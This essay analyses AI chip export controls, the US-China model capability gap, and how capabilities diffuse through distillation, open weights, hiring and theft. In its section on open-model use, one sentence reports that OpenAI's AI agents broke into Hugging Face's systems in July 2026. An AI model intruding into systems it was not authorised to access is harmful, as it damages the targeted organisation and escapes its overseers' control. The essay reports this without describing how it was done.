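The controls have never cut off the supply completely. The 2022 rules restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with each other, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, until the US government banned it in October 2023. The Decoder reported that in 2025 the government let Nvidia sell China the H20, another chip with reduced performance. A more recent licensing policy covers the H200, which matches the H100 in computing power and has more memory. Exporters have to show that these sales won't reduce the capacity available to US customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Epoch AI notes that US rules also generally let Chinese companies rent chips located outside China, as long as the customer isn't under sanctions and the use isn't restricted.

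Even with these openings, the gap in chips is large, and it is wider for new chips than for the existing stock. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and related estimates. The last two rows are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
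| Leading chip designer's output in 2026 | 23 million (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
| A very large data center | About 1.2 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) | 14 to 1 |

Nvidia sells to many countries, so the second row compares two chip industries rather than what each country buys. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia this year, and on paper each Huawei chip has about a seventh of the computing power of an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI says the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which keeps a chip supplied with data. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon needs the same scarce memory and depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has other important customers.

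Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total of about 2 million. OpenAI alone has 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI. Trade records are consistent with smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

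Rented chips are the biggest unknown. China's 10 percent share counts only the chips in the country, and its developers may have the use of many more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the rented amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure would add a third to the chips inside China. The higher one, which is a ceiling rather than a best guess, would give Chinese companies more than five times what they have at home. Legal sales could also change the balance quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. They would also more than double its stock at the end of 2025.

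### The capability gap since 2023

Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The gap in index points changed a good deal more during 2025. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023.

| Date | Chinese model | Score | Best US model at the time | Score | Gap |
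|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | o1 | 142.7 | 3 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated | 141.8 | o3 | 146.8 | 5 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 5 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 9 |

Each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the January gap could be close to zero, but the December gap is too large for that uncertainty to explain. Epoch AI reports an average gap of 8 points since January 2026 between the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and the best closed ones.

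The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In November of that year, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, to be the best Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. For 2026 it gave direct comparisons:

| Chinese model | Closest US model | Lag |
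|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to scaling01, it ranked third on a widely used index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the smallest on record.

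There is no clear sign that the gap, measured in months, has widened. It has averaged seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index. On CAISI's tests it was six to eight months in the first half of 2026, even though the gap in new chips had become enormous by then.

### Why the tests disagree

A small gap in test scores can conceal a large gap in ability. CAISI (2026) models the chance that an AI system solves a task as

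p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ the difficulty of the task. It then puts ability on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds of success (the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing). DeepSeek V4 scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so on the same task GPT-5.5 has

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 solves half the tasks of some kind, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent. But if the tasks are so easy that DeepSeek V4 solves 97 percent, GPT-5.5 can't do much better than 99.8 percent. The same difference in ability shows up as 43 percentage points in one case and 3 in the other.

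On a set of difficult high school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite programs in another language, the two models scored 44 and 78 percent. A claim that China is 3 percent behind therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the tests were.

The measured gap also depends on who picks the tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could prepare for, put the gap at eight months. Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, placing it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored 42 percent on PortBench, which isn't public, against 61 percent for Opus 4.8. CAISI is part of a government with a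 stake in the answer, but it reproduced the developers' own results on a public science test, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain its lower scores.

Some of the disagreement is about which ability to measure. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general ranking suggests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in about 20. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at hacking. But GLM-5.2 had the opposite pattern. It matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 at hacking, but its overall ability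 only matched that of a six-month-old model.

All of these tests compare models that outsiders can use. Developers also have unreleased models, so the gap between the two countries' best internal models could be larger or smaller than the measured gap.

### DeepSeek's models and its chips

DeepSeek is the best-known case of a developer doing well with limited hardware. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. xAI's Grok 3 came out a month later, used almost 90 times as much compute and scored slightly lower on the index.

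Comparing R1 with Grok 3 overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, though. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also from February 2025, scored two points higher than R1 with about eight times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek was less efficient than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though their estimate was very imprecise. R1 therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek had software secrets worth a factor of 90, but it does show that a developer can get close to the frontier with a fairly small training run.

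DeepSeek's best-known figure is the $5.576 million cost of training V3, the model behind R1. The V3 technical report, from December 2024, bases this on 2.788 million hours on H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes staff and the later training that turned V3 into R1. If DeepSeek's experiments and other research used nine times as much compute as its final training run, as OpenAI's did, the total would be about $56 million at the same rent. DeepSeek's actual ratio could be quite different, but a rival that budgeted $6 million to build V3 from scratch would almost certainly have failed.

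V3 was also trained on chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, so it is poor evidence of what a developer can do under the stricter rules that followed.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem, but that bans on advanced chips were. In more recent leaked remarks, he discussed Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own infrastructure in detail. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* checks several of Liang's claims, along with one from the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan is right, Chinese hardware can already support a large training run, though there may not be enough of it for experiments as well.

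Other Chinese developers have made similar complaints. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that they were cautious in January about their chances of overtaking the United States. At a conference in Beijing that month, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI used large amounts of compute for future research, while the Chinese industry used most of its compute to serve existing customers. These companies have a reason to blame chips for being behind, and some would like the controls lifted. But the complaint is specific, and it fits the evidence from inside AI developers that experiments take most of the research compute.

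CAISI compared DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4 Pro, with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI had found DeepSeek behind on cost as well as capability. But V4 was still no closer to the frontier than Chinese models had been on average since 2023. Moonshot then got closer with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as V4. At least one Chinese developer therefore still expects larger models to be worth building.

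### How closely the lag matches the chips

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a country with seven times its rival's compute and the same methods would be about nine months ahead. The measured average lead is seven months, which seems to fit the compute-bound view. The match may be a coincidence, because models are trained by individual developers, each with only part of its country's compute.

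Training runs are a better comparison. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used roughly 15 times as much training compute as the leading open-weight Chinese models of 2025, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. With equal methods, that advantage would give a 13-month lead. Chinese developers were considerably less than 13 months behind, so software, whether their own or borrowed, must have made up part of the difference.

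Chinese developers may be borrowing from American models. In a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), two committee chairmen conclude that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The chairmen want tougher rules and aren't neutral, but the problem they raise affects the whole comparison between chip holdings and national leads. If Chinese developers can copy part of what American chips produced, a short lag doesn't show that progress needs few chips, because it might only reflect how long copying takes.

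The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI reports that top scores on the index have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, and it found separately that progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024. A seven-month lag therefore equaled about 4 points before the acceleration and equals about 8 now. Cunningham and colleagues equate 6.5 points with each 2.7-fold increase in training compute. At that rate, a constant seven-month lead would have grown from 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold in effective compute.

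That would partly support the compute-bound view, which predicts that the lead widens as the chip gap widens. But other data point to a steadier lead. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, the blogger tomwong001's reading of CAISI's chart from May 2026, shows the two countries' best models improving at about the same rate and staying roughly 450 Elo points apart. And a 3.4-fold advantage is still much smaller than the 15-fold difference in training compute.

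Delays make it hard to link changes in a country's chip supply to changes in its models. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained processors from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled or smuggled many of these parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. While it lasts, Chinese chipmakers' output depends partly on foreign parts that export controls were meant to block.

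Stockpiles also lose importance quickly. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock grows at that rate, chips that make up 10 percent of it today will make up 4 percent in a year and less than 2 percent in two. A Chinese company that stocked up on chips in 2023 could have kept up through 2025 and still be badly short of compute by 2027.

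There is also no way to observe what China would have bought without the controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Even with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, they might not have been able to pay for nearly as many as those two companies. Having less money therefore probably explains some of the chip gap and some of the capability gap.

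France offers a rough comparison, because its developers haven't had the same trouble importing chips. Mistral AI, the leading French company, released a model in May 2025 that scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 had scored four months earlier. Permission to buy chips isn't enough to reach the frontier, which is evidence against treating export controls as the main reason a country falls behind. It is only weak evidence against the compute-bound view, because Mistral is a small company that couldn't have bought chips on the scale of OpenAI.

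### Whether the controls preserved a lead or spurred efficiency

The best evidence that a chip shortage held China back comes from the second half of 2025. In July, Alibaba's best Qwen3 model scored about 145 on the index. The strongest later releases from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, through the start of December, scored about the same, while the best American score rose to 154. Most leading Chinese models of 2025 took between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Chinese developers had therefore improved their models quickly for half a year with nearly constant training compute before progress stopped. We would expect this pattern if better methods can keep improving models trained with a fixed amount of compute for a while, but not indefinitely.

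Mertens and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from their regression, that no country is likely to keep its dominance in AI without superior access to compute. On this view, the controls would be worthwhile if they kept Chinese developers from running experiments and training on the American scale, even if they didn't stop Chinese progress.

But half a year is a short time, and the plateau didn't last. By June 2026 GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.2, and Kimi K3 was probably closer still to the frontier on general tests. Some of this progress may have come from more chips, including rented ones, and some from better software. There are no public figures on these models' training compute that would show how much each contributed.

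The opposing view is that the controls made Chinese developers better at using the chips they had. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to more compute-efficient models and to greater use of Chinese chips, which already run some popular models and have begun to train others. R1's small training run and V4's low running costs fit this account. If it is right, the controls may have produced a lead of some months, but also a competitor that needs less American hardware and whose methods will be even more effective if it ever gets plenty of chips.

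Nobody has shown that the chip shortage made Chinese methods more efficient, which would require evidence that they improved faster than they would have with more chips. Efficient methods save money for every developer, and American companies have been looking for them too. More chips would also have let Chinese researchers run more experiments, so the shortage probably changed what they worked on more than it increased how much they discovered.

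The controls probably helped preserve the American lead, but by much less than the difference in chips would suggest. The country with more chips has stayed ahead throughout, as the compute-bound view predicts. But that view predicts the size of the lead poorly, and it didn't predict that the lag in months would show no clear sign of widening while the gap in new chips grew.

The next year should give a better test. Huawei's foreign parts are running out, and Ahmed (2026) already warns of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If China imports few H200s and its models fall further behind in 2027, the compute-bound view will look much stronger. If the gap stays the same, analysts will have to find out how many chips Chinese developers were renting abroad before they can interpret the result.

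## How capabilities have spread in practice

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips, and borrowing may explain part of how they did so. A capability can reach other developers by at least six routes, which differ in what the receiver gets and how many chips it needs.

| Route | What the receiver gets | Compute the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method | A full training run, plus tests to get the method working |
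| Staff moves | Know-how, including what didn't work | A full training run, with fewer tests |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the knowledge that something is possible | Its own experiments and a full training run |
| Open-weight release | A finished model | Enough to run the model |
| Distillation | Some of a model's behavior | A base model and a little extra training |
| Theft | Methods or a finished model | A training run for methods, running costs for a model |

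### Methods that spread as ideas

Two years after OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the training cost, according to Pilz and colleagues. Small developers may have to wait for a similar fall in cost before they can use a published method.

Sometimes rivals can come close to matching a system when they know only the outline of its method. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, in late 2020 but didn't publish the details until July 2021. By then a small academic team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the general design. It scored 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, against 90 percent for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute. Withholding the details therefore kept rivals from coming close for only about seven months. Rivals also benefit from simply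 knowing that a problem can be solved, because they then know the effort is worth making.

Researchers also take know-how with them when they change jobs. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded Mistral AI in spring 2023 and released a 7-billion-parameter model that September. It scored 111 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 105 for Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 113 for the 70-billion-parameter version. That was fast for a new company, but Meta had published a good deal about how it built its models, so it's hard to say how much the founders' experience contributed.

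Hiring can also help the leading developers, who can pay more than the universities and smaller companies they recruit from. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leading developers also read their rivals' papers.

A rival can also make the same discovery independently, which security can't prevent. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found" weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They also gave no dates beyond "in recent months", so the discoveries could have been days or months apart.

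That interval matters because a software lead is worth less if rivals can soon rediscover the secret behind it. Two companies reached similar results within months of each other, which is some evidence that rivals can. However, both had enormous amounts of compute and could draw on the same published mathematics. A developer without a comparable model might not have found anything.

### The spread of reasoning models after o1

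OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024. The table shows how models released after that scored on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI collected the scores from several testers and developers, so differences of a few points may not mean much.

| Release | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1-mini | 60% |
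| November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 56% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 75% |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72% |
| January 2025 | R1 distilled into a 32-billion-parameter model | 62% |
| January 2025 | s1-32B, from Stanford and others | 60% |
| July 2025 | LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B | 74% |

Alibaba released a reasoning model eleven weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and DeepSeek nearly matched the full version of o1 about six weeks after that version's release. Anthropic may have been faster still, since Epoch AI reports a rumor that it had reasoning models working internally within about two weeks of the announcement. These delays are all counted from when OpenAI made its work public, though, and OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time earlier.

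The followers didn't need as much compute as OpenAI, either. Epoch AI's rough estimates put R1's training compute at a tenth of o1's.

On other tests, catching up took longer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research company SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran the models on benchmarks typical of the period. R1 fell 12 points short of o1-preview on the combined score, and an updated R1 closed the gap only in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Roughly, the idea spread in weeks and the full capability in four to nine months.

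Reasoning models spread by several routes. Alibaba and DeepSeek first had to work out how to build one. DeepSeek then released R1's parameters, which gave everyone else a finished model, and used R1's outputs to train smaller ones.

### Distillation

DeepSeek's smaller models show why distillation is so cheap. It trained them on about 800,000 examples from R1, averaging 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. One of the models it trained this way was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the examples costs

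6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations

Alibaba had used about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations to train the base model, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 5,000 times as many as the distillation used. The distillation needed so little compute only because Alibaba had already trained the base model and DeepSeek had already trained the teacher.

Distillation preserves some abilities better than others. On a well-known set of mathematics problems, R1 scored 97 percent and a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 72 percent and the small model scored 34 percent, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

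Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a rival's model across a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The estimate is loose because the evidence mixes savings in data with savings in model size. Distilled models may also be better at tests than at real work. Copying a model's answers isn't a full substitute for reinforcement learning, so a developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need to do some reinforcement learning itself.

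A follower can also distill a rival's closed model by collecting its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

A follower can begin distillation only once it has access to the stronger model, and a new training run may then take three months. A leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers.

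### Finished models and the chips behind them

Releasing a model's parameters removes the largest barrier to having its capability, the cost of training, and can't be undone. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

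The common-cause table predicts that when chips limit progress, capabilities will spread slowly and mainly to those with chips. Released model parameters are a serious problem for this prediction. Suppose chips are the only thing that matters, and one company outspends everyone to train a model that nobody else could. If it releases the parameters, others have the capability the same day, because they don't have to repeat the training.

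A receiver still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it. Epoch AI assumes that a compressed model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter, so Kimi K3, with its 2.8 trillion parameters, would fill about 1,400 gibibytes of memory. An RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming card, has just under 30 gibibytes, so holding the model would take 48 cards. At the 2025 price of just under $2,500 each, the cards would cost about $120,000, not counting other equipment and the extra memory needed while the model runs. A small company could afford this, but it could not have afforded to train K3.

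Forty-eight cards wouldn't be enough to serve millions of customers, however, or to run millions of AI researchers. That would take chips on the scale of the largest companies, and these are scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what benchmarks cost to run, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year. This helps everyone who runs models, including the companies with the most chips.

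So the table is wrong about access to a finished capability, but it may be right about how much work a country or company can get from that capability. Access matters most when a single copy can do harm, such as by helping someone build a weapon. For economic output or AI research, the number of copies matters more.

Theft of a model's parameters has much the same effect as an open release, except that only the thief benefits, at least at first. Leaks can be fast. In February 2023, Meta gave the parameters of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Theft by a competitor or a government is much harder to date, because the thief wants to hide it and the victim may not notice or disclose it. Nobody can therefore reliably estimate how long capabilities take, on average, to spread this way.

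Stolen methods are less immediately useful than stolen parameters, since the thief still has to train its own model. They may be more useful in the long run, because they also help with later models. A stolen model starts to fall behind as soon as the leader improves, unless the thief can improve it too. Improving it may not require a new base model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and attributes all of the improvement to post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Someone with a copy of a rival's model and enough skill and compute could try the same thing.

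### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how long a frontier capability takes to reach the public depend heavily on how the delay is measured. AISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both give estimates, as do two less formal sources. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones that developers can't prepare for, while yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index.

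| Source | Test | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from April to June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | 7 |
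| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Not given | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Not given | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | Recent leading models | 2–3.5 |

Epoch AI's estimate that open models lag closed ones by four months is probably too low. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed model is clearly better after allowing for uncertainty in the scores. This favors open models, especially when the scores are imprecise. The lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score. Epoch's index also relies largely on public benchmarks, where open models tend to look better than they do on private ones.

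The sources also differ on the trend. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag peaked at nearly ten months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk. In the LessWrong analysis, it was smallest a month later, when R1 came out. These findings are compatible because R1 was a reasoning model and V3 wasn't. A single release can move the figure so much that a trend line starting in December 2024 shows rapid catching up, while one starting in January 2025 may show the opposite.

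Cloutier and colleagues try to avoid this by measuring how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new kind. They find that the time has halved with each generation. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the first reliable AI agent. But GPT-5.2, released soon afterwards, scored higher on their tests, and open models took six months to match it. The halving is therefore a tentative pattern, based on only three generations and sensitive to the choice of starting point. The researchers also report that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

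A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability when the best models have just improved sharply. The open models AISI tested matched closed ones from November 2025 to February 2026. In April 2026, two new closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability AISI had seen. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will match those gains as quickly. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

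### From the frontier to a single graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and about 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, but 12.4 months in a ranking based on users' votes. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the 12.4-month lag may be closer to what people experience.

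Memory is the main limit on such a card. An RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes. Epoch AI sets aside about 2 for general overhead and 6.6 for keeping track of 8,000 tokens of text, which leaves room for around 40 billion parameters. Modern reasoning models often write much more than that. Keeping track of 20,000 tokens takes 15 gibibytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters. Agents that work for hours could need even more memory, although there are ways to reduce it.

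The delay may therefore be longer for the abilities that matter most now. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecasts that one RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in CAISI's tests. If both are right, the capability will have taken about two years to get from the frontier to a single card. The forecast is one practitioner's guess, but the 2025 estimate is old for this field and may no longer hold.

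The two delays call for different measures to contain a dangerous capability. A government can at least try to find out who is running a model while the model needs a rack of expensive chips, but it has no hope of doing so once the model fits on a gaming card.

### Who uses open-weight models

People may take a long time to start using a capability they already have access to. According to Cloutier and colleagues, almost nobody did economically valuable work with R1, despite the excitement over its release. They think this changed in mid-2026 with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which can do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's models profitable. By August, Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

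Price is a large part of the appeal of open models. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' listed prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far, so the costs aren't quite comparable. Control matters too, since customers can modify an open model, keep their data in-house and rely on the model not to change.

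In November 2026, the two House committee chairmen who had accused Chinese developers of copying American models also criticized American companies for using Chinese ones. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. The chairmen consider this a security risk and worry that companies that come to depend on the models would need years to replace them. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their examples show that well-known companies use Chinese models, but not how much of their work the models do.

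Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that only the most successful releases get any use at all. Most of the hundreds of open models therefore add little to diffusion, and diffusion would slow considerably if a few developers stopped releasing their best work.

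### Whether secrecy is slowing the spread

Some of those developers have been moving toward closed models. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing others. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta has since moved toward closed ones, though it reportedly plans to offer open versions eventually. Baidu did the opposite after R1, opening models it had meant to keep closed. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it at first let only selected security partners use it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October, Epoch AI was listing it as the best open-weight model for hacking, so its weights had been released by then.

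The leading American developers have become more guarded about their methods, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report illustrate, though not only for commercial reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic published two AI-assisted attacks on cryptographic algorithms and noted that they didn't affect any system in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The weaknesses in the December statement do affect cryptography in use, and the two companies won't publish their methods (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026), which protects the public as well as the companies.

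Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones has grown only from three months to four, and AISI's has shrunk, which suggests that secrecy isn't slowing diffusion a lot. But these estimates count from a closed model's release, and developers can hold a model back. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Fable. With a 114-day delay, a model four months behind the public frontier could be nearly eight months behind what the leader had internally, minus any time the follower held back its own model.

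Stable lags also don't show that ideas are spreading as easily as before. Followers may be learning less from papers and making up for it with distillation, which works without knowing how the leader trained its model. If so, secrecy about methods will matter more once leaders also stop selling access to their best models. Rivals would then have to rely on hiring, theft or their own research, and those with few chips would lose the most. The cryptography discoveries suggest that if a rival has a frontier model and the chips to run it, its own research can be enough, even when the leader has released neither its model nor its methods.
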